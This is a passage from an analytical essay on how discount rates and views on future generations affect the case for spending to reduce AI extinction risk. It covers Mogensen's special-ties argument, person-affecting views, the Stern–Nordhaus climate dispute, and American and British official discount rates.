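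Kinship also seems to cover only one's own family. A future Kenyan is no more distantly related to a typical American than a living Kenyan is, so the American has no kinship reason to prefer the living one. Mogensen answers that all living people together decide about problems such as climate change or AI risk, and everyone born later will be their descendant. He imagines two mothers who can save exactly two of three drowning people. Each mother has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Neither has any special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their own two children. He leaves open who belongs to this "world community", and whether a group's reasons give its members any reason to act.

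Suppose the weight halves with each replacement generation until it reaches 1/500, about 640 years from now, and then stays there. If we expect humanity to last another million years, the early generations add about 2 to the multiplier and the rest add about 50. The multiplier is then 53 and the break-even is 0.017%. If the weight kept halving instead, the multiplier would be 3 and the break-even 0.30%.

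Special ties can justify a moderate multiplier if humanity's prospects are poor. With the same weights and a lasting extinction risk of 0.19% a year, the multiplier is about 2.6 and the break-even is 0.35%. But even a 1% chance that humanity gets through the dangerous period and lasts a billion years adds about 500 to the multiplier. Mogensen accepts that his view still allows very large demands on people alive today.

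It also doesn't oblige anyone to use these weights. He thinks we may favour ourselves over our descendants but don't have to, since nobody criticises a parent for putting a child first. He thinks we must favour nearer descendants over later ones to some degree, but much less than we are allowed to. On this view, a government that gave every generation nearly full weight would break no duty to its own citizens.

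### Is it a loss if someone is never born?

Besides how much a later person's welfare counts, extinction raises the question of whether it is a loss when someone who would have had a good life is never born. Parfit's child exists, and the glass that cuts her foot makes her worse off, but someone who is never born because of an AI catastrophe is not worse off in that way.

A single yearly rate mixes the two questions together. A 1% rate gives a baby born next year 99% of full weight, but someone who sees no loss in a person never being born would give that baby no weight if the catastrophe came first. The table below shows the multiplier for each combination of answers, assuming that the danger comes in about ten years and, for those who count everyone, that the expected future is a million years.

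| | Later welfare counts in full | Later welfare discounted at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never being born is a loss | 25,000 | 3.2 |
| Never being born is not a loss | 1.25 | 1.24 |

The bottom row includes only people born before the catastrophe. If creating people has no value, the rate of time preference hardly matters.

The bottom row is the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Jan Narveson said in 1973 that morality is in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), calls this the intuition of neutrality. Couples deciding whether to have a child don't usually think they must count the child's future happiness as a reason to have it. Officials estimating the value of a safer road count the people it saves but not the descendants those people will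 have. Broome found the intuition attractive but concluded that it is false.

To put numbers on his argument, suppose Ann's welfare is 10 and she could have a child whose welfare would be 5 or 8. If having the child is as good as not having it at either level, then the two outcomes with the child are equally good. But a welfare of 8 is better for the child than 5, and Ann is equally well off in both.

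A defender can say instead that having a child is neither better nor worse than not having one, without being equally good. That leads to another problem. Compare three outcomes:

| | Ann | Child |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | never born |
| B | 10 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 8 |

C seems better than B, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. If C were worse than A, then B would be worse than A too, and adding the child in B would not be neutral. So if adding the child is neutral, C can't be worse than A, even though the only differences are a loss for Ann and a supposedly neutral addition. Broome calls this neutrality greedy, because it cancels out a real harm. In the same way, if survival saves 8 billion people and also leads to trillions of "neutral" births, the births could cancel out the lives saved, and we could no longer say that survival was better than extinction.

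Another objection is Parfit's non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. If a person would never have been born without the dumping of nuclear waste, and her life is still worth living, the dumping hasn't made her worse off, so a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to protect her. The view even has trouble with the 1.25 in the table, since a programme that costs 1% of GDP would change which children are born in the next ten years.

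This is a strong objection to the strict view, but it doesn't show that extinction deprives anyone. We could accept Parfit's own principle that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. This explains what is wrong with the waste dump without implying anything about whether more people should live.

Most people also think it would be wrong to create a child certain to suffer terribly. If misery counts against creating someone, it's hard to see why happiness shouldn't count in favour. The philosopher Johann Frick answers by comparing this to promises. We have a reason not to make a promise that we will break, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. The comparison fits how many people think about having children. Whether it justifies treating misery and happiness differently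 depends on whether welfare matters only because it is good for people who exist, which is what the two sides disagree about.

A middle position, often called the critical-level view, holds that a new life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is half the welfare of a typical life, each future person gets about half weight. This is one of the few arguments for a flat reduced weight that gives a specific number. But the number depends entirely on the threshold, and if the threshold were above the welfare of a typical future life, extinction's effect on unborn people would count as a gain.

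### What economists and philosophers recommend

Two surveys asked experts on discounting what pure rate of time preference governments should use for effects more than 100 years away. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed economists. They contacted 627 people who had written on discounting in 103 leading economics journals since 2000, and used 197 responses, collected in 2014. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) then sent the same questions to philosophers for *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

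| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts identified | 627 | 46 |
| Responses used | 197 | 29 |
| Gave a pure rate of time preference | 180 | 14 |
| Median rate | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Most common answer | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplier at the median | 5.7 | 34 |
| Break-even at the median | 0.16% | 0.026% |

The economists' answers ran from 0% to 8%, with a mean of 1.1%, and 38% of them chose 0.1% or less. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm a claim by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that experts broadly agree on a rate at or near zero. If we average the economists' multipliers, following Weitzman's method, the answers of 0.1% or less are enough on their own to bring the average multiplier above 10 and the break-even below 0.09%. Using the mean rate of 1.1% instead gives a break-even of 0.30%.

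The philosophers' median deserves less confidence, because it comes from 14 people, a few of whom gave high rates. Almost half of those who replied gave no numbers, and many were uncomfortable with reducing the question to a formula. Their comments are more informative than the median. One thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to "those nearer and dearer to us", and suggested a positive rate that falls to zero over a few generations, which is close to the pattern Mogensen defends. Another rejected pure time discounting altogether.

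Some of the rates include more than time preference. One economist suggested about 0.2% to allow for catastrophic risk, and a philosopher thought it reasonable to put existential risk into the rate. Adding a separate allowance for extinction risk to those answers would count that risk twice. The survey questions were about public projects with long-term effects, not about whether it is a loss if people are never born, so an expert could answer 0% and still think that extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

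### From reasons to numbers

The table lists each reason with the kind of weight it supports. The multipliers assume that humanity can expect to last another million years, except where a row gives its own extinction risk.

| Reason | What it supports | Multiplier | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth doesn't matter | No reduction | 25,000 | 0.00004% |
| Later people will be richer, or money could earn a return | No reduction for lives | 25,000 | 0.00004% |
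| The living can't give up everything | A limit on spending, with no reduction in weight | 25,000 | 0.00004% |
| People are impatient in their own lives | A rate within each life (3% here), none between generations | 18,000 | 0.00005% |
| A life adds value only above a threshold | A flat reduced weight (half here) | 12,500 | 0.00007% |
| Endless totals can't be compared | A yearly rate, which can be as small as we like | No upper limit | No lower limit |
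| Special ties to nearer descendants | A weight that falls, then levels off at 1/500 | 53 | 0.017% |
| Humanity may die out anyway | A yearly rate equal to that risk (0.19% here) | 14 | 0.064% |
| Never being born is not a loss | A horizon at the date of the catastrophe | 1 to 1.25 | 0.72% to 0.9% |

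## What does the Stern–Nordhaus dispute over climate policy show?

Economists have already had a long public dispute over the pure rate of time preference in the debate about climate change. In 2006 Nicholas Stern, then an economist in the British government, called for immediate deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions in a report known as the Stern Review. He put the cost at about 1% of world GDP a year. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had studied climate policy for three decades, thought the cuts should start small and grow over time. Much of their disagreement came from how they discounted the future.

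### The Ramsey rule, term by term

Stern and Nordhaus were arguing about the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government marks down future costs and benefits in money. Both built it from the Ramsey rule:

**r = δ + η × g**

The first term, δ, is the pure rate of time preference, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. Multiplying η by g gives the yearly rate at which an extra dollar loses value because of growth, so a government with no time preference would still discount money if it expected people to get richer.

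| | Stern Review (2006) | Nordhaus (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Falling value of extra consumption, η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth of consumption, g | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Social discount rate, r | 1.4% | about 5.5% |
| Value today of $100 of damage in a century | $25 | $0.41 |

Damage a century away counts 60 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. Time preference accounts for a factor of 4 and the growth term for a factor of 15. So even if Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and kept his other numbers, he would have valued that damage at a fifteenth of Stern's figure.

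### How the rates drove the carbon prices

In *Accounting for well-being*, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) compared the two sides' carbon prices, meaning the harm that one more ton of carbon does, in today's money. Stern's central estimate was about $310 a ton and Nordhaus's was about $13.

At the time, Nordhaus's computer model, DICE, set η at 1, as Stern did, but its δ started at 3% and fell to about 1% over 300 years. When Nordhaus reran DICE with Stern's δ of 0.1%, the price rose from $13 to about $150. That change alone raised the price nearly 12-fold, while Stern's estimate was 24 times Nordhaus's. A further small change to DICE, which made the worst case more alarming, raised the price to $400, above Stern's figure.

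The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2007) made the same point without a climate model in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. In his example, we give up 1% of GDP now to prevent a loss of 5% of GDP a century from now. With Stern's numbers, each dollar spent prevents losses worth $4.50 today. With a discount rate of 6% and growth of 2%, which Weitzman thought most economists would find reasonable, it prevents losses worth about 9 cents.

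### Ethics or market returns

Stern defended his δ on ethical grounds. He held that people's welfare should count equally whenever they live, so the only reason to discount future people's welfare is the chance that they will never exist. Nordhaus started from people's behavior, using interest rates and returns on investment to measure how much extra they demand later for giving something up now. He argued that a climate policy that earns less than ordinary investments leaves later people poorer than they could have been. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) quotes him attributing Stern's conclusions to "an extreme assumption about discounting".

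Weitzman sided with Nordhaus on method. He called Stern's position paternalistic because it ignores the preference for the present that people reveal when they save and invest. He thought economists should separate their own tastes from other people's. But he conceded that we may learn little from market behaviour about how to weigh the welfare of our great-grandchildren.

Dasgupta largely accepted Stern's δ of 0.1% but objected to his η. In a model economy where investment returns 4% a year, Stern's two numbers imply that people should save 97.5% of GDP, while the British were saving about 15%. This is a more extreme form of Arrow's difficulty, and Dasgupta proposed a higher η to address it. But with δ at 0.1%, η would have to be about 6.5 to bring saving down to 15%, and Weitzman gives 1 to 4 as the plausible range. With η at 2, δ would have to be 2.8%. The model leaves out technical progress,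 which would reduce the saving it recommends, so neither 6.5 for η nor 2.8% for δ is a good estimate of anyone's values.

Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) complained in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* that Stern had presented only one ethical tradition and ignored agent-relative ethics, which allows people to care more about those close to them. They traced this view to David Hume and thought it probably matches how most people in the world think. Mogensen's later argument from special ties belongs to the same tradition, though it supports a weight on future generations that levels off rather than one that falls at a constant rate.

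Stern and his co-authors replied that the critics were attacking a calculation that was not central to their case. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007), in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, rest the case on physical effects such as water shortages, rising seas and extreme weather, and ask whether 1% of GDP is a fair price for avoiding most of them. They call models that add up damage over centuries "grossly simplistic" and say no such model should settle a policy. This is partly right, because a reader who worries about 5°C of warming can find 1% of GDP cheap without choosing a value of δ. But much of the damage from that warming would come after everyone now alive has died, so the reader still has to care about later people to some degree.

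The market evidence also gives less guidance than its defenders suggest, because there is no single market return. Weitzman puts the historical return on US Treasury bills at about 1% and on shares at about 7%. Which return applies to climate benefits depends on whether they rise and fall with the economy. If they do so about half the time, in Weitzman's rough treatment, the right rate for a century is 1.7%, close to Stern's. The Ramsey rule with his preferred numbers also predicts a safe return of 5.9%, nearly six times the actual one. Weitzman ended up between the two camps. He averages the weights, so an even chance of 6% and 1.4% gives a rate of 2% over a century.

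The dispute repeated an earlier one. In 1992 the economist William Cline used a δ of zero and a full discount rate of 1.5% to argue for aggressive emissions cuts, and Nordhaus objected on the same grounds. Dasgupta noted that the Stern Review doesn't mention Cline's work.

### Where the parameters stand now

Stern has kept δ near zero. He returned to discounting and fairness between generations in *Ethics equity and the economics of climate change* (2015).

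Nordhaus has changed his numbers several times. Between 2006 and 2007 he cut δ from 3% to 1.5% and raised η from 1 to 2, which left the full rate almost unchanged. The 2016 version of DICE kept δ at 1.5% and lowered η to 1.45. In the 2023 version, which Nordhaus built with Lint Barrage, δ is 0.1% and η is 0.95, and a separate risk premium, instead of a high δ, keeps the full rate above 4%. The new numbers fit low returns on safe assets, and Nordhaus has not adopted Stern's ethical views.

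The economists who answered Drupp and colleagues' survey fall between the two positions of 2007, with a median δ of 0.5%.

### What the same numbers do to the value of survival

For an AI catastrophe, δ alone sets the weight on later people's welfare. Stern's 0.1% gives a multiplier of 25.7 and a break-even probability of 0.035% for the $9,000 programme. Nordhaus's 1.5% gives a multiplier of 2.4 and a break-even probability of 0.38%. This tenfold difference is larger than the factor of 4 that the same gap in δ produces for damage a century away, because the multiplier also adds up all later centuries.

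The full discount rates matter much less, because the people an AI programme would save in the near term are alive today. If all the money is spent now and the danger comes in ten years, saving a life then is worth 87% as much as saving one now at Stern's rate of 1.4%, and 58% as much at Nordhaus's 5.5%. Counting only living people, the break-even rises from 0.9% to 1.04% at Stern's rate and 1.56% at Nordhaus's, which is 1.5 times as high as Stern's. If the money is spent evenly over the decade, the factor is about 1.2.

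It is easy to discount future lives at the full rate by mistake. Putting Stern's well-known 1.4% into the multiplier formula gives 2.5, a tenth of what his δ implies and almost the same as Nordhaus's result. The full rate includes a growth term, which applies to money, not to lives. The money value of a life rises as people get richer, and if a year of life brings the same welfare at any income, that rise exactly cancels the growth term, leaving only δ.

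This also undermines the use of market returns to find the multiplier. Weitzman lists three sets of numbers that all produce a rate of 6%, and for climate policy he treats them as interchangeable. For extinction they are very different:

| Pure time preference, δ | η | Full rate with 2% growth | Multiplier | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 6% | 2.0 | 0.45% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 6% | 3.2 | 0.28% |
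| 0% | 3 | 6% | No limit | Close to zero |

We can infer the sum of δ and η × g from an interest rate, but not how much each contributes. Nordhaus's revision between 2006 and 2007, for example, barely changed his discount rate but would have raised his multiplier from 1.6 to 2.4 (taking the earlier δ as a constant 3%). His 2023 numbers would raise it to 25.7, unless the risk premium also applies to future lives, in which case it would be about 1.7. He includes that premium because the benefits of climate policy are largest when the economy does well. Nobody has shown that this is also true of the benefits of preventing extinction, and whether it is would affect the multiplier more than anything else in the 2023 revision.

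### Richer descendants

Economic growth weakens the case for acting early on climate change but strengthens the case for preventing extinction. Climate damage falls on people who will probably be much richer than we are. If consumption per person grows 1.3% a year, they will consume 3.7 times as much as us in a century, and at 2% more than seven times as much. Nordhaus wanted to wait mainly because these richer people could more easily afford the cost. Extinction would prevent them from existing, so the richer they would have been, the greater the loss.

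We can estimate how much their higher incomes add to the loss. A life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, about 4.5 times what an average American consumes. With that as a starting point, η determines how much more a richer life is worth:

| | Stern's numbers | Nordhaus's 2007 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier with no growth | 25.7 | 2.4 |
| Multiplier with growth continuing for ever | about 90 | 2.5 |
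| Break-even with growth | 0.01% | 0.36% |

With Stern's η of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, and at a δ of 0.1% the total includes thousands of years of doublings. With an η of 2, welfare approaches a ceiling, so people who are already well off gain little from further growth. The figure of 90 depends on growth of 1.3% a year lasting for millennia, which is hard to believe, but the direction seems right. If so, allowing for growth widens the gap between the two sides on both carbon prices and extinction, because it lowers Nordhaus's carbon price and raises Stern's extinction multiplier.

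Dasgupta wanted Stern to raise η, and thought this could strengthen or weaken the case for climate action, depending on whether the risk of terrible outcomes outweighs the expected growth. In the extinction calculation, a higher η only reduces the extra value that comes from descendants being richer. With an η of 2 and a δ of 0.1%, the multiplier would be about 30.

### Stern's chance of extinction

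Stern's 0.1% represents the annual chance that a disaster ends humanity and leaves nobody to benefit from climate policy, not impatience. Over a century this comes to 9.5%. Stern didn't need a careful estimate, because cutting emissions does little to change the chance of an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, and any small figure gives much the same carbon price.

AI policy is different because it aims to lower this chance. Ord's estimate for AI alone, 10% over the next century, is about as large as Stern's allowance for all causes combined. Someone who accepts Stern's ethics and Ord's risks should therefore use the 0.19% a year implied by Ord's combined figures. This gives a multiplier of 14, about half of what Stern's own number gives.

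It then matters whether a programme makes AI safer permanently or only for the decade in which it runs. Removing a tenth of the AI risk for one decade adds about seven months to the 540 years that humanity can expect at 0.19% a year. Removing a tenth permanently adds about 32 years, more than 50 times as much. A permanent reduction lowers the discount rate itself, so a multiplier with a fixed rate would miss nearly all the benefit. A lasting method for checking whether AI systems are safe might have this effect. A programme that has to be paid for again every decade would lose the advantage, because its costs would grow along with its benefits.

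### The insurance argument

Weitzman thought Stern might have been right for the wrong reasons. He doubted the low discount rate but took seriously Stern's fear of catastrophe. Estimates at the time gave about a 3% chance that warming would exceed 6°C within a century, and nobody has enough experience of such a world to say how bad it would be. When we estimate a probability distribution from limited data, we have to give extreme outcomes more probability than a standard bell curve does, a pattern economists call fat tails. In Weitzman's model, fat tails make the expected value of an extra guaranteed unit of consumption infinite, because survivors in the worst cases have almost nothing and would gain enormously from a little more. He concluded that climate spending should be seen mainly as insurance.

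Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, applied this idea to AI when he introduced a lecture by Jones in 2023. According to notes published by his lecture series, Markus' Academy, he said that AI and climate change both carry fat-tail risks, which affects the discount rate, and that AI is harder to keep from spreading than nuclear weapons. In the simpler of the two models Jones presented, the discount rate does not affect how much AI a society should use. In the other, a higher rate makes society willing to accept more risk of extinction. Lashkari's later comparison with climate change concerned only the size of budgets.

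Weitzman's infinite value doesn't apply to extinction, because it comes from desperately poor survivors and extinction leaves none. The loss from extinction is the number of lives times the value of each, which is finite unless the multiplier is infinite. The insurance argument does apply in a weaker form, since a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a premium even if the most likely outcome is no loss. But working out how large the chance must be to justify a given premium still requires a multiplier.

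His practical advice is also harder to follow for AI. He wanted governments to raise emission cuts steadily, spend heavily on detecting early signs of runaway warming, and reconsider after ten or twenty years. He admitted that this approach fails if the warning comes too late or nothing can be done by then. Jones's benchmark puts the whole AI danger within two decades, so a government that waited twenty years for better information could spend the entire period of danger waiting.

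## What do governments' own discount rates imply?

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about what discount rate a government should use. For ordinary cost-benefit analysis, governments publish a rate and expect officials to apply it to flood walls and vaccines alike. At the higher American rate, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 1.5% to justify the $9,000 programme, even counting every future generation. That is higher than the 0.9% required when counting only the living, without discounting.

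### The American rates

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations, sets the discount rates in a document called Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB tells agencies to do each calculation at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate is for costs that reduce people's consumption, and the 7% rate is for costs that displace private investment, which would have earned roughly 7%.

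The Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2% in 2023. According to OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023), government bonds had yielded 1.7% a year after inflation over the previous 30 years, and a switch to a different inflation index added 0.3 points. The rate was lower for effects further in the future. According to the National Law Review, it was 2.0% for effects up to 2079 and dropped gradually to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172.

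The revision lasted little more than a year. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked it and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, a group critical of the change. American agencies are therefore back to discount rates of 3% and 7%.

OMB also publishes a separate list of rates every year under Circular A-94, and these are easy to use by mistake. The March 2026 memo (OMB 2026) states that they don't apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment. They are for narrower questions, such as whether an agency should lease or buy a building.

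### The British rates

British officials follow the Treasury's manual, the Green Book, which from 2003 to 2026 set a rate of 3.5%. The 3.5% comes from the Ramsey rule and includes 1% for the risk of catastrophe. The rate fell to 3.0% for effects 31 to 75 years away and to 2.5% after that, and since 2018 calculations have stopped at 125 years, according to HM Treasury. Health has had its own rate of 1.5%, which leaves out the growth term because a year of good health doesn't lose value as people get richer.

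In December 2025 the Treasury asked Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, the economists whose work on averaging discount rates came up earlier, to review all this. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) describes the worry behind the request, which was that 3.5% undervalued the long-term benefits of large investments. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended 3%, built from different parts:

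| | Rate up to 2026 | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Falling value of extra consumption, η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth of consumption, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Further 1% | allowance for catastrophe | premium for risky benefits |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The first four recommended numbers give 1.875%. The reviewers rounded this up to 2%, partly because long-dated British government bonds were yielding about that much after inflation, and then added the 1%.

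The Treasury published its response on 28 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026), and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 3% rate in his Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026). The university's announcement mentions a commitment to review the rate every five years but doesn't list the rest, so the other proposals discussed below are the reviewers' advice and not necessarily government policy.

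The cut from 3.5% to 3% left δ unchanged, though it looks like a decision to care more about the future. The lower rate makes a bridge's later benefits worth more, but in an extinction calculation δ sets the weight on later lives. A British official who used 0.5% before the review would still use 0.5% after it and get the same multiplier of 5.7.

Rates elsewhere in Europe are similar. The European Commission's guidance on assessing new laws uses 3%. In 2021 France cut its rate from 4.5% to 3.2%, which combines 1.2% for a riskless project with 2% for the risk of an average one. Germany's environment agency separately specifies δ, the part of the rate that matters here, and values climate damage with δ at 1% and again at 0%. In the running example, a δ of 1% gives a multiplier of 3.2, and a δ of 0% gives a multiplier with no upper limit.

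### One rate, two effects

An official discount rate combines two effects described earlier. The multiplier for future people lowers the break-even, and the delay between the spending and the danger raises it.

Suppose the government pays the whole $9,000 today and the catastrophe would come in year ten. At 7%, $9,000 grows to about $17,700 by then, so the programme's benefit in year ten must be at least that large. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth $1 million times the risk, so the programme breaks even at a risk of 1.8% if only living people count. If future generations count too, dividing by the multiplier of 1.2 lowers the break-even risk to 1.5%.

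| Constant rate | Where it appears | Multiplier | Break-even, only the living | Break-even, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | UK, health | 2.4 | 1.0% | 0.44% |
| 2% | US, 2023 to 2025 | 2.0 | 1.1% | 0.55% |
| 3% | US, lower rate; UK since the 2026 Budget | 1.6 | 1.2% | 0.75% |
| 3.5% | UK before the change | 1.5 | 1.3% | 0.84% |
| 7% | US, higher rate | 1.2 | 1.8% | 1.5% |

The two effects cancel at a discount rate of about 3.8%. Above that, a planner who counts all future generations at the official rate has a higher break-even than one who counts only the living and doesn't discount. Spreading the payments over the decade lowers the break-even, but at a 7% rate it is still at least 0.9%.

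Falling rates raise the multiplier only slightly, because by the time the lower rates apply, decades at the higher ones have already removed most of the weight on later years. The British schedule before the change raises the multiplier from 1.5 to about 1.6, and the 125-year limit removes half of that gain. If the 2023 American rate fell steadily to 1.1% after 2079 and stayed there, the multiplier would rise from 2.0 to about 2.2.

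An analyst can use different rates for the two effects, and there is a decent argument for doing so. The 7% rate represents what the money could have earned elsewhere, which is a good reason to require larger benefits from a programme if they take ten years to arrive. But it doesn't measure how much a person born in 2200 matters. Using 7% for the wait and Britain's δ of 0.5% for the multiplier gives 1.8% / 5.7, or 0.31%.

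### How Shulman and Thornley pass the 7% test

The strictest official rate doesn't stop every programme. Shulman and Thornley chose 7% deliberately, as the least favourable rate that American guidance asks for, and their package from the first section still passes. The full calculation goes like this:

1. The package cuts the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying falls by at least 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 points.
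3. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. All the costs fall at the start and all the benefits at the end of the decade, so the benefits shrink by 1.07 to the power of 10, to $646 billion.

Americans already alive in 2025 account for 80% of the life-years, so their share of that is $517 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. The package would stop being worth its cost at a discount rate of about 12% if we count all Americans, and at nearly 10% if we count only those already alive.

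The 80% is probably too low here. Their value of a statistical life is the same at every age, so the right share is the share of people, not of life-years. In the steady population from earlier, people alive now account for 77% of the life-years at stake in ten years' time, close to the figure Shulman and Thornley calculated from real data, but they make up 87.5% of the people at stake. With that share, the benefit to people alive now is about $565 billion.

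The package removes about 5.4% of the 1.85% risk taken from Ord's estimates. If that share is right, the package breaks even at a risk of 1.15%, or 1.4% if only Americans alive in 2025 count. Ord's estimates are above both figures, but a reader who thought the true risk was half what Ord estimates would reject the package in either case.

In the more generous version, the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is worth $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%. The benefits come to $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost, compared with 1.6 times in the cautious version. The larger cut in risk raises the ratio of benefits to costs by a factor of 5, the higher value of life by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by only 1.5. Whether officials should use 3% or 7% is worth arguing about for a programme that only just passes or fails, but for this package it matters much less than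 whether the spending cuts the risk by 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points.

### Lives discounted as if they were money

Shulman and Thornley hold the value of a life at $7 million for the whole decade. This is cautious and makes little difference over that period. Over longer periods, holding the value constant becomes a serious mistake, the same one as putting Stern's full 1.4% into the multiplier formula.

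Health economists have long argued about whether to discount health at the same rate as money. One of the consultants in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* points out that people can't trade or save health as they can money. Britain's 1.5% health rate deals with this by leaving out growth. Freeman and Groom would rather have one rate for everything, so they propose putting a money value on health in each future year, letting that value rise over time, and discounting it like anything else. If the value of health rises 2% a year, they say, the result is practically the same as using the 1.5% rate, because a value that grows at 2% and is discounted at 3.5% shrinks by about 1.5% a year overall.

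An analyst who switches to the single rate and forgets to let the value rise gets a very different answer:

| Official rate | Value of a life stays fixed | Value of a life grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.75% | 0.31% |
| 3.5% | 0.84% | 0.44% |
| 7% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

These are the break-evens when everyone is counted and the danger comes in year ten. At 3%, leaving out the growth more than doubles the break-even, a larger effect than switching from the British rate before the review to the one after it.

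Agencies already raise the value of a life for growth from one report to the next, so it is easy to forget that they don't do so within a single calculation. EPA's figure of about $12.2 million for 2021, which Shulman and Thornley cite, includes an adjustment for rising real incomes. If an agency values a death in 2036 at today's figure, and then in 2036 values the same death at that year's figure, it will get two different answers only because the reports have different dates.

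How fast the value should rise is uncertain. If it rose by 1% a year, half as fast as incomes, the break-even at 3% would be 0.55%. Freeman and Groom accept 2% as a default but want the Treasury to measure the relationship between income and what people pay for health.

The same point applies to the lower discount rates that several governments now use for the distant future. In the review, nearly all of the decline comes from uncertainty about growth, not from giving later generations more weight. Using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, Freeman and Groom found that ordinary ups and downs were too mild to produce much of a decline, and that only the possibility of a lasting slowdown in growth did so. If growth slows, people in 2150 will be poorer than we expected, so money will be worth more to them, but the monetary value of a life will also be lower, and for lives the two changes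 largely cancel. A lower rate for uncertainty about growth is therefore no reason to raise the multiplier, although a lower rate for uncertainty about δ would be.

### A catastrophe allowance that counts the risk twice

Britain's old rate included an extra 1% that the Treasury added for "catastrophic risk". Freeman and Groom found that this 1% mixed three risks in unstated proportions: that humanity dies out, that any one person dies, and that a project becomes obsolete.

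Only the first of these belongs in a multiplier, because births make up for individual deaths, as before, and a new technology can make a railway pointless but can't make being alive pointless.

If the full 1% a year were extinction risk, it would come to nearly 10% a decade and 63% a century. The yearly rate would be about five times the one implied by Ord's estimates and ten times Stern's allowance. The risk per decade would be far above the 0.44% at which the programme breaks even under the health rate. Even if AI accounted for only a tenth of the 1%, the risk from AI would be about 1% a decade, more than twice the break-even level.

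The health rate of 1.5% is δ plus the 1%, so an analyst who uses it in a break-even calculation makes the double-counting mistake described earlier. The fix is to take the 1% out and put back only the extinction risk that the programme can't remove. With δ at 0.5% and a background risk of 0.19% a year, the multiplier is 4.3 instead of 2.4 and the break-even falls from 0.44% to 0.22%. (The 0.19% includes AI, so the true background figure is a little lower still.)

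Freeman and Groom would keep the 1%, but as a premium for the fact that most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them less. It would no longer reflect the risk of extinction. They add a separate disaster term, which is negative, so disasters lower the rate instead of raising it as they did under the old reading. Both readings make sense, for different disasters. Future benefits are worth less if nobody may be there to receive them, but more if people survive in poverty and need them badly.

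That reasoning leads the reviewers to a proposal that seems well suited to AI safety. For what they call social insurance, meaning projects that protect society against severe shocks, they would replace the 1% premium with −0.5%, which gives a rate of 1.5%. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. In *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries adds flood defences and climate adaptation to these, and welcomes the idea as close to how actuaries think about risk.

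Judging by the examples, an AI safety programme should qualify, since it has the same purpose as measures against the largest terrorist attacks. The theory fits such a programme less well because it rests on helping impoverished survivors, so it has the same problem as Weitzman's insurance argument. It would fit refuges or emergency food stocks better, since they help people who survive a catastrophe.

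The low rate also causes a problem if the value of life grows over time. Growth of 1.5% a year, the reviewers' own figure, would cancel the 1.5% discount for the first 30 years. After that the recommended rate drops to 1.0% and then to 0.75%, so a life-year in 2126 would count for more than one today, and the total would grow without limit. Stopping at 125 years gives a multiplier of about 3.8 and a break-even of 0.24%. Letting the value of life grow more slowly as the rate falls would fix part of the problem, for the reason given above, but only if an official noticed it.

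### Rules for later generations that analysts skip

Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), officials have also had to repeat the calculation with δ set to zero when a proposal has effects beyond 50 years and involves very large and practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations. This lowered the 3.5% rate to 3%. For lives, setting δ to zero lowers the 1.5% rate to 1% and the break-even from 0.44% to 0.31%.

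The American guidance of 2003 is weaker because it allows, but does not require, agencies to add a calculation at a lower but positive rate when a rule has important effects across generations. An American agency analyzing extinction risk could therefore follow the guidance, report results at 3% and 7%, and leave out the only calculation in which the welfare of people born after about 2100 noticeably affects the result.

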